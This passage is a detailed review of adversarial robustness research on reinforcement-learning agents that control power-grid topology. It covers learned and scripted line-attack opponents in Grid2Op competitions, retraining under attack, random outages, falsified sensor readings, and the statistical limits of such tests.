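An attacker may not have such a copy, so Pan and colleagues also tested transfer attacks, in which the opponent trains against one agent and then attacks another. They used the KAIST agent, the NANYANG agent (third at WCCI 2020), and D3QN, a baseline agent that comes with the competition software. They trained three opponents against each agent. Every opponent attacked every agent three times, and only the lowest of the three scores counted. Each cell of the table gives the average score, with the number of steps survived in brackets.

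| Opponent | Against KAIST | Against NANYANG | Against D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 (790) | 2.7 (451) | −80.5 (128) |
| Trained on KAIST | −81.7 (18) | −64.9 (98) | −91.2 (27) |
| Trained on NANYANG | −49.2 (118) | −50.6 (186) | −92.2 (27) |
| Trained on D3QN | −23.1 (444) | −6.8 (409) | −94.1 (25) |

The opponents trained on the KAIST agent were highly effective against all three agents. Keeping an agent's code secret would therefore offer little protection if an attacker could train against another strong agent on the same grid. Opponents trained on D3QN did poorly against the other agents. D3QN lasted only 128 steps even without attacks, so its blackouts probably gave an opponent little information about which lines mattered.

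In the second column, the opponents trained on the KAIST agent did more harm to the NANYANG agent than the opponents trained on the NANYANG agent itself, with scores of −64.9 and −50.6 respectively. Training against the NANYANG agent had evidently missed some more damaging attacks. A learned opponent therefore gives only a minimum estimate of an agent's weakness. Any blackout it causes shows a real weakness, but a better-trained opponent might succeed where it fails.

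The agents' ranking also reverses under attack. Without attacks, the KAIST agent scored 45 points more than the NANYANG agent. Against opponents trained on the KAIST agent, it scored 17 points less than the NANYANG agent and lasted 18 steps, compared with 98. That comparison is unfair to the KAIST agent because the opponents had trained on it. But the KAIST agent also failed sooner against opponents trained on the NANYANG agent, lasting 118 steps compared with 186, although the two agents' scores were almost the same. Against opponents trained on D3QN, which had trained on neither agent, the KAIST agent scored 16 points less but lasted 35 steps longer.

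Pan and colleagues conclude that the KAIST agent is probably more brittle and that a good score on an undisturbed grid does not guarantee robustness. The first conclusion is plausible but is based on three opponents per agent. The KAIST agent's collapse establishes the second, because one clear counterexample is enough. Pan and colleagues also suggest that the NANYANG agent may have benefited from its design, which combines two agents and chooses between their actions according to the state of the grid.

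### Were the agents fragile, or was the test too hard?

Pan and colleagues take the collapse under attack as evidence that grid agents trained by reinforcement learning are fragile. This follows only if a better agent could have kept the grid running.

They attacked once every 50 steps, or 5.76 times a day, while the 2020 competition's opponent attacked once a day. If each attack lasted four hours, as in the competition, a line would have been under attack for 48 of every 50 steps, and the agent would have had ten minutes to recover between attacks. Omnes and colleagues thought that one attack per step would probably make the problem unsolvable. This rate is far below that, but it is also far from the conditions the Baidu agent was built for.

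The higher attack rate does not explain the average of 7 steps, because most of those runs ended after one attack. It matters more for the scripted opponents, but a rough calculation suggests that it is not the full explanation there either. In Chauhan and colleagues' test, the Baidu agent completed 16 of 24 weeks with about seven attacks each, so roughly one attack in 18 led to a blackout. With the same risk per attack, the agent would have lasted about 500 steps in Pan and colleagues' scenarios. It lasted 155 steps against the weighted-random opponent, which implies that about one attack in four led to a blackout.

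The short recovery time could explain some of this difference. Pan and colleagues give only the approximate share of lines that the opponent could attack, so those lines may also have been more dangerous than the ten maintenance lines of 2020. A faulty installation is less likely, because the agent completed every scenario when nothing attacked it.

Other work also suggests that agents can withstand frequent attacks. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tested two kinds of learned agent against an opponent that disconnected random lines up to four times a day. Agents trained on several goals survived 90% of the steps, and an agent trained on a single goal survived 66%. The single-goal agent survived only 59% when the limit was two attacks a day, so the number of attacks alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

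Pan and colleagues did not test whether the attacks were survivable, which is a bigger gap in the argument. They removed lines from the list of those to attack if losing them caused an immediate blackout, but a line could stay on the list if its loss led to an unavoidable blackout a few steps later. A blackout after 7 steps could therefore mean that the agent chose badly or that no choice would have helped.

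The transfer attacks succeeded, and Pan and colleagues argue that the opponents learned which lines are critical rather than merely exploiting one agent's quirks. But if losing the same lines defeats several agents with different designs, part of the problem may lie in the grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* reports results for twelve versions of an agent that differed in when they restored the original configuration. On a grid with 14 substations and an opponent, none completed an episode, and they survived between 4.6% and 5.0% of the steps. Such similar results may mean that no action could have saved the grid after the attacks, but a flaw common to all twelve versions could also explain them.

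There is some evidence that survival was possible for the KAIST agent, because a version that Pan and colleagues retrained under attack lasted several times as long. They did not retrain the Baidu agent, so it is unclear whether it could have survived. A search could help answer this. Trying each of the 66,918 substation actions as the first response to each of the 100 possible early attacks would take about three hours at the simulator speed estimated earlier. If some action cleared the overloads and the agent missed it, the agent was at fault. If no single action worked, a sequence of actions or redispatching might still have saved the grid, so only a longer search could show that the agent was not at fault.

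The results are also uncertain because they come from only ten scenarios. The standard errors describe variation between three trials on those same scenarios, so they don't show how results would change with other scenarios. The gap between 864 steps and 7 is too large to be due to chance, but it may be specific to those ten starting states.

The Baidu agent failed to handle some single-line losses at the start of these scenarios, and random attacks usually missed those losses. The results do not establish general fragility. An operator would want to know about such losses even if no agent could have survived them, because that would mean the grid was not N-1 secure to begin with.

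### Learned opponents since 2021

Omnes and colleagues had named opponents with trained policies as future work, but few researchers appear to have followed Pan and colleagues in training one to disconnect lines in Grid2Op. Peter and Korkali (2025) write in *Quantum-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Security Assessment* that they tested a variety of opponents and that an opponent may use a learned policy, but they report figures only for a scripted opponent. It disconnects the most heavily loaded lines at fixed intervals until it has used up its budget of lines.

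Even that simple rule was very damaging on a grid with 14 substations and line loading raised by 20%. An ordinary learned agent survived 28 of 100 steps on average when two lines were missing at the start, and 11 when four were. The opponent in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by the same two researchers, attacks at every step, but it too follows a fixed rule.

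In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) trained an attacker in Grid2Op, but it alters the measurements the agent receives instead of attacking lines. At each step, the attacker can do nothing, replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or shift the readings by up to 10% to steer the agent towards a particular action. It learns how much each option is likely to reduce the agent's reward over time. Unlike Pan and colleagues' opponent, it can therefore learn when to attack as well as how.

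This design also avoids the problem of attacks that no agent could survive. Tjhay and colleagues compare each attacked run with a run of the same agent on the same grid without false readings. If the agent keeps the grid running only without the false readings, the decisions it based on them caused the blackout. A line attack doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because it changes the grid as well as the agent's view of it.

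*ROAM* (2026) provides further evidence that trained attackers can exploit the habits of particular agents, though it does not study line attacks in Grid2Op. Its agents change the grid's settings so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date, a method called moving target defence. Against a trained attacker, one measure of the defence worsened by a factor of 2.6 for one agent and 1.9 for another, each on the grid where that agent was most vulnerable.

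Optimisation can also find damaging attacks. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) looks for the set of line losses that forces the operator to cut off the most consumption. A grid with 186 lines has about 48 million combinations of four lines, but the paper cites earlier work in which screening reduced these to roughly 68,000 (about 0.14%) and still kept the worst case. This kind of search finds weaknesses in the grid, while a learned opponent can also find weaknesses in the agent, such as a line loss that the grid could survive but the agent handles badly.

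Most work on grid agents still uses scripted opponents. *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* describes its tests as adversarial, but its opponent is the weighted-random one from 2020. It also counts a run as a success after 288 steps, when an agent has normally faced only one attack. The regional opponents of the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge were scripted too. According to Krame Kadurha and colleagues, each scheduled its attacks about 32 hours apart on average, and the attacks lasted two hours on average.

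A trained opponent would be hard to use fairly in a competition. If the organisers trained one against last year's winner, it would probably be hardest on agents that resembled that winner. They could train a separate opponent for each entrant, but some opponents would learn better than others, as the NANYANG agent's results show. An agent could then score well because its opponent had trained badly.

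## Does training against an opponent make an agent more robust?

A learned opponent would be hard to use fairly in a competition, but it could be useful in training because an agent needs practice with the line outages it handles worst. The clearest evidence that such practice works comes from a 2021 experiment, in which training against a learned opponent helped a great deal, much more than training against scripted ones did.

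### The organisers' comparison

Omnes and colleagues ran four agents from the two 2020 competitions on both tests to look for an effect of training. Three came from the robustness track, where teams could train against the opponent. The fourth was a strong agent from WCCI 2020, which had no opponent.

| Agent | Built for | Score without attacks (WCCI test) | Score with attacks (robustness test) | Share of score lost |
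|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | robustness track | 71.21 | 61.05 | 14% |
| Huawei | robustness track | 63.97 | 52.42 | 18% |
| State Grid | robustness track | 73.73 | 45.00 | 39% |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 | 67% |
| Reconnects lines only | baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 | 58% |

The WCCI agent lost 39 points, two thirds of its score, while the Baidu agent lost only a seventh. Luck with the attacks is unlikely to explain the WCCI agent's fall, since Lehna and colleagues' learned agent varied by only 17 points between the best and worst of 30 random draws. Omnes and colleagues read the results as a sign that training under attack works, but say they cannot fully conclude this from a single strong WCCI agent.

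Besides the small sample, another problem is that the three robustness-track agents also beat the WCCI agent by 6 to 16 points on the WCCI test, which had no attacks. Training under attack may have made them better at running a grid in general, or they may have been better for other reasons. The second explanation is plausible because their teams had about four more months to work on them.

The WCCI agent's username also suggests that it came from Hongsheng Zeng, who later co-wrote the paper on the Baidu agent. If so, comparing the two agents partly means comparing an early and a late attempt by the same people. The difference would reflect everything they changed in between, including the evolutionary training method that gained the Baidu team about 10 points.

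The State Grid agent does not fit the theory well. It also came from the robustness track, yet it lost 29 points under attack, about twice as many as the untrained baseline. Omnes and colleagues point out that it had already failed one scenario on the WCCI test and owed its high score there to low energy losses. The robustness track gave no points for low energy losses, so part of the 29-point drop may come from lost savings rather than extra blackouts.

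To isolate the effect of training, one would have to train the same agent twice, for equally long, and change only the attacks.

### Retraining one agent under attack

Pan and colleagues came close to doing this with the KAIST agent. They trained it for 100 epochs (rounds of training) without attacks, then for another 100 epochs against an opponent. One version faced random attacks, another faced weighted-random attacks, and a third faced the opponent that had learned to attack the KAIST agent. This time the opponent was frozen and the agent learned, so the agent had to find

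max over θ of J(θ, θ′), with θ′ fixed

in the same notation as before. The first 100 epochs mattered, because training proved difficult when it started from a random network.

The tests again used ten scenarios of up to 864 steps, or three days, with one attack every 50 steps. Each row of the table gives the average score of three trained models, with the steps survived in brackets. Pan and colleagues tested each model three times and kept the lowest score.

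| Trained against | No attacks | Random attacks | Weighted-random attacks | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 41.2 (738) | −72.1 (65) | −72.9 (44) | −76.5 (46) |
| Random | 42.2 (746) | −60.2 (102) | −51.4 (141) | −85.7 (24) |
| Weighted random | 44.9 (776) | −69.3 (91) | −54.9 (108) | −82.8 (39) |
| Learned | 56.3 (864) | −24.1 (308) | −16.3 (419) | −39.0 (333) |

Training against the learned opponent gave the best result in every column. Under learned attacks, the agent lasted about 28 hours instead of about four. With one attack every 50 steps, it failed after roughly seven attacks instead of one. On average, it still blacked out well before the middle of the three days, and its score was still far below zero.

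Training against random attacks helped the agent survive weighted-random attacks but showed no benefit against the learned opponent. There the agent scored −85.7, lower than the −76.5 of the agent that had never trained under attack. With only three models in each row, it is hard to be sure that the training did harm.

Longer training alone can't explain the third version's improvement, because the two versions trained against scripted attacks went through the same extra 100 epochs and gained little.

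Pan and colleagues explain the result by saying that a stronger opponent produces a more robust agent. This is plausible, but their figures don't fit it well. The original agent lasted about equally long against the learned and weighted-random opponents, so by that measure the two were equally strong. Yet training against the learned opponent improved the agent far more. Perhaps the learned opponent attacked the same few lines repeatedly, giving the agent more practice with each. The paper doesn't report how often each opponent chose each line, so this is a guess.

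In one example, the original and retrained agents both faced an attack that disconnected the line between substations 9 and 10. One step later, the original agent had an overload on the line between substations 4 and 5. The trouble spread over the next five steps, and a blackout soon followed. The retrained agent had distributed the load better by one step after the attack, and it kept the grid running. Because the difference appeared so early, the retrained agent may have either reacted better or put the grid in a safer configuration before the attack. Nobody measured its N-1 reward, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

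### The missing test

The learned attacks in the last column came from the same opponent that the third version had trained against. Pan and colleagues showed that the agent had learned to withstand that opponent. They do not report training a new opponent against the retrained agent, so it might still have weaknesses that a different attacker would find.

Training against an opponent can fail to make an agent robust, as in the earlier example of a grid with two configurations, one vulnerable to losing line Y and the other to losing line X. An opponent trained against an agent that always uses the first configuration will learn to attack Y. If the agent then trains against that opponent, it will switch to the second configuration and survive every attack. It would look perfectly robust in a test against the same opponent, but a new opponent would attack X and defeat it immediately.

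More generally, if θ is the retrained agent and θ′ the opponent it trained against, then

min over all opponents φ of J(θ, φ) ≤ J(θ, θ′)

so the agent's result against its old opponent is always at least as good as its result against the worst one. The score of −39.0 is an optimistic estimate of how the agent would do against an attacker that had studied it.

Retraining may have done more than adapt the agent to one opponent, because the agent also survived much longer under random attacks, which are spread evenly over all the attackable lines (308 steps, up from 65). But the old opponent seems to have become a weak test. The retrained agent survived about as long against it (333 steps) as against random attacks, although it still lost more points under the learned attacks. An opponent trained on the new agent would probably have done more damage.

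The Baidu agent had trained under scripted attacks, but it lasted only 7 steps against an opponent trained against it. These attacks came more often than in the competition, so the comparison isn't exact, but training against one opponent gave the agent little protection from another.

The missing test would have added little work to the study, because Pan and colleagues already had a method for training an opponent against any frozen agent. Trying every attack sequence could not easily replace that test, since six attacks, each on one of ten lines, can occur in a million different sequences if the agent survives them all.

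### Training both sides in turn

An obvious remedy is to keep going. After the agent has adapted to the opponent, a new round of training lets the opponent adapt to the agent, then the agent to the opponent, and so on. Researchers call this robust adversarial reinforcement learning, and it aims at the full problem:

max over θ of min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′)

Pan and colleagues decided against training the agent and the opponent in turn because earlier research on other tasks had found that this converges slowly and does not make agents more robust. They left it as future work.

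The two-configuration grid shows why such training may never settle. When the agent moves to the second configuration, the opponent switches to X. When the agent then goes back to the first, the opponent returns to Y. Each side keeps beating the other's latest version, but neither improves. The solution to this game requires the agent to choose its configuration at random, but an agent that adapts only to the newest opponent has no reason to do so. Training against a collection of past opponents might keep the agent from forgetting old attacks, though it would take more computing time.

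A larger grid might not behave like this, because it may have configurations that survive the loss of either line. An agent that finds one gains nothing by leaving it. Whether training the agent and the opponent in turn would work therefore depends partly on the grid's spare capacity, and the experiments with a fixed opponent don't show whether it would.

### Random outages on a smaller grid

Outside the competitions, several researchers have trained agents against random outages on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, used an opponent that was equally likely to attack any of five lines. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* copied these settings. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*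 kept four of the five lines as targets.

| Experiment | Substations | Length of a scenario | Attackable lines | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 robustness track | 36 | 7 days | 10 | one a day, 4 hours |
| Pan and colleagues | 36 | 3 days | about 10 | one every 50 steps, or 5.8 a day |
| Manczak and colleagues, and the survey | 14 | 28 days | 5 | two a day, 4 hours |
| *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* | 14 | 28 days | 4 | up to two a day, 4 hours |

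The survey offers the most direct comparison of the three studies on the small grid. It trained the same type of agent five times with outages and five times without, then tested both versions under both conditions. The greedy agent in the table chooses actions by the same rule as de Jong and colleagues' greedy agent.

| Agent | Scenarios completed, no outages | Steps survived, no outages | Steps survived, with outages |
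|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Learned, trained without outages | 78.6% | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Learned, trained with outages | 35.4% | 57.9% | 5.7% |

No agent completed a scenario with outages. Training with outages increased the agent's survival by one percentage point, or about seven hours out of 28 days. The gain is small but probably real, because it appeared with all four action lists and all six input sets tested in the survey, and ranged from about 4 to 15 hours.

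Changing the list of actions had a similar effect. An agent that trained without outages but could use only nine carefully chosen actions survived 5.4% of the steps, almost as many as the agent that trained with outages and had 133 actions.

The completion rate of zero partly reflects the length of the test, since a scenario on this grid lasts four weeks. In de Jong and colleagues' experiment on a grid of the same size, also with two four-hour outages a day, a greedy agent completed 81.8% of separate days. If the risk of failure were the same every day and independent of other days, that agent would complete 28 days in a row only 0.4% of the time. Their best agent, which completed 95.2% of days, would do so about a quarter of the time. The greedy agent in the survey lasted only two and a half days on average, so it did worse than de Jong and colleagues' greedy agent, but much of the difference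 between the two studies' results is due to test length.

De Jong and colleagues had also left out lines whose loss made the grid almost impossible to run. The survey suggests repeating its experiments with a more balanced opponent.

The survey's learned agents may also have trained badly. They stopped improving under outages after 100,000 interactions with the grid, and five times as much training barely helped. Manczak and colleagues got very different results with the same type of opponent. Their best agent, which used one network to choose a substation and another to choose its configuration, survived 64% of the steps. Even their weakest learned agent lasted 2.6 times as long as a greedy one, whereas the survey's lasted about half as long as its greedy agent.

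The difference between the two studies' results more likely comes from how the learned agents trained and how each study chose them for the test. The survey suggests that its newer version of the grid may have changed the results, but if that grid had been much harder, the greedy agents should have done worse too. They did about equally well in the two studies, surviving roughly 11% of the steps in the first and 9% in the second. Manczak and colleagues tested the best of 12 trained models of each type, while the survey averaged five. The choice matters a great deal, because the models with two networks fell into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, although they differed only in their random seeds.

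Manczak and colleagues conclude that agents need to plan several steps ahead when lines can fail, and that their learned agents do this. The greedy agent, which looks one step ahead, performed well without outages but completed no scenario with them. However, they tested each learned agent under the same conditions it had trained in. Their results show that an agent can learn to run a grid with random outages, but they don't measure how much worse it would have done if it had trained without them.

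The same limitation applies to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, in which a separate program for each substation proposes a change and a coordinator picks one of the proposals. A greedy agent survived 96% of the steps without outages but 7.7% with them, and a single learned agent did even worse with outages. Coordinators trained under outages eventually did better than both.

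Training runs of the most successful version, which combined greedy proposals with a learned coordinator, again split into two groups, with some far outperforming the greedy agent and others staying near the level of the single learned agent. One suggested explanation is that only a few of the possible outages push an agent towards safer actions, and that only some runs learned from them. If so, random attacks spend much of the training on outages from which the agent learns nothing, and an opponent that targets the useful ones should help more. That would fit Pan and colleagues' results, but nobody has tested it on this grid.

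The paper also shows that the timetable of attacks is a poor guide to their difficulty. When the same four-hour outages occurred at the same intervals on a grid with five substations and two attackable lines, the greedy agent survived 83% of the steps, and a greedy agent that dealt with the most overloaded substations first survived all of the steps.

Studies on larger grids often change several things at once. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* adds maintenance, storage and an opponent together on its 118-substation grid, where up to three lines can be under attack, one in each area. If performance fell from the smaller grids to this one, it would be unclear how much the attacks contributed.

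### What happens when nothing attacks?

Most hours on a real grid pass without a lost line, so training under attack would not be worthwhile if it made an agent much worse at ordinary operation. The evidence conflicts on whether it does. Pan and colleagues' retrained agent improved from 41.2 to 56.3 on an undisturbed grid and was the only version to complete all ten scenarios. In the survey, however, training with outages cut the share of completed scenarios from 78.6% to 35.4%.

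The order of training may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' agent had already learned to run the grid without attacks when the attacks began, whereas the survey's agent faced outages from the start and may never have learned basic grid operation properly.

The two versions in the survey also trained with different settings. The version trained with outages had an extra incentive to try varied actions, and it used 81 different actions on the undisturbed grid, compared with 28 for the other. Some of its poor performance may therefore come from the settings rather than the outages. Both versions did better when they acted only once a load factor reached 0.99, instead of 0.95. The gap between them also narrowed, with the version trained with outages completing 68.0% of scenarios and the other completing 92.6%.

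A third experiment favours training with an opponent. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, trained agents on a five-substation grid, with and without attacks. They counted how many training steps an agent needed before it could complete a week-long scenario and never fail it in later checks. The checks had no attacks, so the count measures how quickly an agent learned ordinary operation.

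On one of the two scenarios held back from training, an agent that represented the grid as a network of substations needed 0.77 million steps on average without an opponent and 0.11 million with one. For an agent that represented every piece of equipment separately, the averages were 1.45 million and 0.11 million.

The last comparison exaggerates the typical gain. Each average covers only five runs, and a run that never met the target counted as 6 million steps. Four runs of about 0.3 million steps and a fifth that never succeeded would produce almost exactly the average of 1.45 million and its very large spread. In that case, the opponent would have made a typical run about three times faster, not thirteen.

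Attacks probably helped here because the grid came with only 20 training scenarios, and an agent that keeps seeing the same production and consumption meets few unfamiliar situations. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues describe opponents as a way to add the missing variety. The 14-substation grid in the survey has about 1,000 four-week scenarios, so an agent there had less to gain from extra variety.

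But variety doesn't explain Pan and colleagues' result. Random attacks should add at least as much variety as learned ones, but training against them left the KAIST agent's score on the undisturbed grid almost unchanged, at 42.2.

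## Which failures does a line-attack test leave out?

Training against an opponent gives an agent practice only with the failures that the opponent can cause. In 2020, the opponent could disconnect any of ten lines, one at a time, for four hours, on a grid whose measurements were always correct. On a real grid, power plants and substations fail too, storms bring down several lines in an hour, and control rooms sometimes receive wrong data. The organisers left out some of this to keep the competition solvable and some because other systems normally deal with it. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope with the failures that were left out.

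### The other 49 lines

The organisers kept the list of attackable lines short to limit the difficulty, and Omnes and colleagues left a longer list to future work. The short list leaves 49 lines untested, and it can also reward an agent for leaving the grid exposed to the loss of those lines.

In the earlier example, lines A, B and C carry 300 MW to a town, and losing either A or B overloads another line. Suppose the opponent could attack only B and C. An agent could protect the grid against the loss of either one by moving 35 MW of production closer to the town, but protecting it against the loss of A as well would take 60 MW. The two solutions would do equally well under attack, and the one without protection against losing A would cost less.

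The organisers could look for such gaps by simulating the loss of each of the 59 lines once an hour over the 24 test weeks. This would take 237,888 simulations, or between six and seven minutes at the simulator speed estimated earlier. It would show whether the agent had prepared for each loss, but not whether it could have recovered.

Letting the opponent attack every line would create a different problem. De Jong and colleagues found that some losses leave a grid almost impossible to run, so adding lines to the opponent's list is useful only if someone first checks which losses are survivable. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* combined the best settings from its experiments into one agent for the 14-substation grid. Under outages, that agent survived 8.6% of the steps and completed no scenarios, while a similar agent completed 97.8% of scenarios when there were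 no outages.

### Power plants and substations

According to Kelly and colleagues, N-1 security covers the loss of a generator or a load as well as a line, but the competition opponents attacked only lines.

Attacks on power plants would be hard to add to Grid2Op. Under its general rules, a run ends if any generator or load is disconnected, although the 2020 competition tolerated the loss of one plant. The simulator also takes production and consumption from a prepared schedule in which the two already match. When a large plant fails on a real grid, other plants have to make up the missing power within seconds, which can change the flows on lines far from the fault.

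The grid's security may also depend on one plant. If the agent in the example moves 60 MW of production to a plant near the town, no single line loss causes an overload. If that plant then fails and the distant one replaces its output, the lines carry 300 MW again. Nothing overloads at first, but the grid can no longer withstand the loss of line A. A test with only line attacks would not reveal this dependence.

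Substation faults can be worse still. The lines, plants and consumers at a substation connect to shared conductors called busbars, and a fault on one busbar can disconnect everything attached to it. An agent that has practised only single-line losses could lose three or four lines at once at one substation.

### Several lines at once

Limiting the attacks to one line at a time helped keep the competition solvable, and it matches the N-1 standard. But storms and coordinated attacks can take out several lines at once, and preparing for two losses is much more expensive than preparing for one. If the example grid had to survive the loss of any two lines, line C might have to supply the town alone. The operator would then have to move 180 MW, three times as much as for any single loss.

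The number of cases grows quickly when several lines can fail together. The 2020 grid has 1,711 possible pairs of lines, and both lines are attackable in only 45 of them. On the 118-substation grid, the opponent attacks at most one line in each of three areas, whereas a storm is likely to hit neighbouring lines. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* nevertheless describes this opponent as a model of malicious or extreme events.

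In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Peter and Korkali tested a much harsher opponent. They used the 14-substation, 20-line grid and raised its load by 25%. Their agent had two neural networks, one for ordinary conditions and a larger one that took over when any line's load factor passed a threshold. The reward favoured doing nothing, penalised unnecessary changes and overloads, and grew with survival time.

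The opponent could act at every step and attack any line. According to its published formula, it disconnects every line loaded above a threshold, or every attackable line if none exceeds the threshold. Each run began with one to five lines missing, and Peter and Korkali averaged the results over all combinations of missing lines. The table gives average survival on a scale that goes up to 100.

| Lines missing at the start | Combinations | With the agent | Without an agent |
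|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 190 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

Peter and Korkali take this as evidence that the agent stabilises the grid under severe conditions. The figures are hard to accept as they stand, because the agent does better with five lines missing than with one.

The opponent's formula is also inconsistent with such long survival. All 20 lines were attackable, so the opponent would have disconnected every one at the first step with no heavily loaded line, causing an immediate blackout. The opponent that ran must have attacked less than the formula implies, perhaps because Grid2Op's limits on attacks blocked most of its moves.

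The grid's layout gives another reason to doubt the results. The grid is based on the standard IEEE 14-bus system, in which one substation has only a single line. That line is among the missing lines in one in 20 of the single losses and a quarter of the five-line combinations. Losing it splits the grid, which normally ends a run, so average survival should be at most about 95 with one line missing and about 75 with five. The reported average for one missing line fits that limit, but the average for five is far above it. Perhaps the agent could reconnect the missing lines before the simulator checked the grid.

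A program that only reconnects lines would have been a better comparison than no agent. In the survey's tests with outages, disabling the rule that reconnects lines cut a learned agent's survival from 4.7% of the steps to 2.4%. Peter and Korkali call their work a proof of concept, and it does not establish how well a learned agent can handle several simultaneous losses.

Competition attacks also left the line undamaged, and the agent could reconnect it within hours. But a storm that knocks over a tower can keep a line out for weeks, long enough for the grid to go through many evening peaks and perhaps a second fault.

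### An opponent everyone knew

The final test in 2020 used unseen weeks, so agents that had adapted too closely to particular scenarios scored worse. Marot and colleagues report that one team lost 10 points between the validation and test phases for this reason. But the validation and test weeks came from the same statistical distribution and had the same disclosed opponent, so an agent that had adapted too closely to that opponent would have lost no points for it.

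The organisers tested agents in unfamiliar conditions in the competition's other track, on renewable energy. Entrants trained their agents on five energy mixes with between 10% and 30% renewables, and the test used mixes the agents had not seen, including one slightly outside the training range at about 32%. All seven scenarios that no agent completed came from the two mixes with the most renewables. The results on unseen mixes suggest that agents had not learned to run the grid equally well under every mix.

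The robustness track could have done something similar by attacking a different set of ten lines in the final test or changing the timetable. Grid2Op's published settings list the attackable lines by name, so changing them would take minutes. The organisers would have needed longer to make sure that agents could survive the new losses. Entrants who had prepared for the announced opponent might also have found a different one unfair, though a warning that the final attacks would differ could have addressed that.

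### How much can 168 attacks show?

A 24-week test with one attack a day contains at most 168 attacks, or about 17 per attackable line. Most agents face fewer, because a blackout cancels the rest of that week's attacks.

Suppose that an agent has the same probability p of failing after every attack and that the attacks are independent. It then survives n attacks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

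p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attacks survived without a single failure | n | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 168 | up to 1.8% |
| One line, whole year | 17 | up to 16% |
| One line, December to February | 4 | up to 53% |

An agent with a perfect score could therefore still have a failure rate of 1.8%, or about one blackout every eight weeks if it is attacked daily. When a single line is attacked in winter, the agent could fail more often than it succeeds and still record no failures in the test.

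No agent came close to a perfect record in 2020. The Baidu agent completed 16 of 24 weeks in Chauhan and colleagues' test. If those weeks were a random sample, its true completion rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%. But the organisers picked the weeks for variety, so the test is better at finding weaknesses than 24 ordinary weeks would be, and its failure rate can't be applied to a normal year.

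Any test of this length can miss rare failures. An agent that caused an average of one blackout a year, a rate a grid operator would consider disastrous, would complete 24 weeks without a blackout 63% of the time.

The stable ranking of the leading teams suggests that the test could separate agents whose scores were far apart, but detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. If chance moves scores as much as it did in Lehna and colleagues' repetitions, the organisers would have to run the test about 34 times on each agent to measure the difference between two agents with a standard error of 1 point. At 30 minutes per test, this takes 17 hours per agent, which is feasible for the finalists but not for every submission.

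The scoring rule added more noise. Marot and colleagues found that an agent could lose up to 20 points in a scenario by failing only a few steps before the do-nothing agent. They also wanted a way to filter out scenarios with a "hot start", in which the grid is under strain from the beginning. The agent then has little chance to prepare, so its result depends heavily on its first few actions.

### When the agent's data is wrong

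The opponent disconnected lines but never altered the data the agent received. When a line went out, the agent saw this at the next step, along with the correct flow on every other line. Real control rooms have faulty sensors and missing readings, and an attacker might falsify data instead of disconnecting anything.

Tjhay and colleagues studied falsified readings separately because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no detailed method for measuring robustness. They tested Lehna and colleagues' learned agent in 35 runs of up to four weeks on the 14-substation grid. Three programs falsified the agent's readings without changing the grid itself.

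The random program imitates faulty equipment. At each step, it has a set probability of corrupting one reading of production, consumption or flow. One time in five it replaces the reading with zero, and otherwise it multiplies it by a random factor. Each error lasts six steps on average, so about one reading is wrong at any time when the probability is 20%, and about six are wrong when it is 100%.

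The gradient program deliberately attacks the agent, using only the agent's outputs and not its parameters. It nudges each reading slightly up and down to measure how the agent's output for its chosen action changes, then shifts all the readings to make the agent less likely to choose that action. It changes no reading by more than 10%, because earlier research had found that grid operators' usual data checks miss errors up to that size.

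The third program is the learned attacker described earlier. Tjhay and colleagues limited its options by keeping only the most promising combinations of readings and grouping similar target actions.

Their measures of robustness include the loss of total reward, the time until a blackout, the reward per action, the readings most likely to change a decision, and the number of decisions that changed. They also scored how similar each new action was to the original, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For example, two actions that each change two connections at the same substation, with one change in common, score 0.75, which is the average of 1 for the same substation and 0.5 for the shared change.

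In this study, Tjhay and colleagues used "resilience" to mean recovery. They measured how long the reward kept falling after an attack, how long it took to recover, and the total loss. They made similar measurements of how far the grid's state moved from its state in the undisturbed run.

| Source of false readings | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity to original action | Steps for the grid's state to recover |
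|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 6.1 | 0.005 | 331 |
| Random, 100% | 33.7 | 0.004 | 304 |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 0.240 | 452 |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.025 | 1,057 |

Under random errors, the agent's total reward and survival time stayed above 90% of their normal levels except when a new error appeared at every step, though it took many more actions to achieve this. The gradient program did even less damage. Under the learned attacker, survival time, total reward and reward per action all fell below 30% of normal. That attacker changed only about one decision in 19, so those decisions must have been important ones. The grid's state took almost four days to recover from these changes, compared with about one day after random errors.

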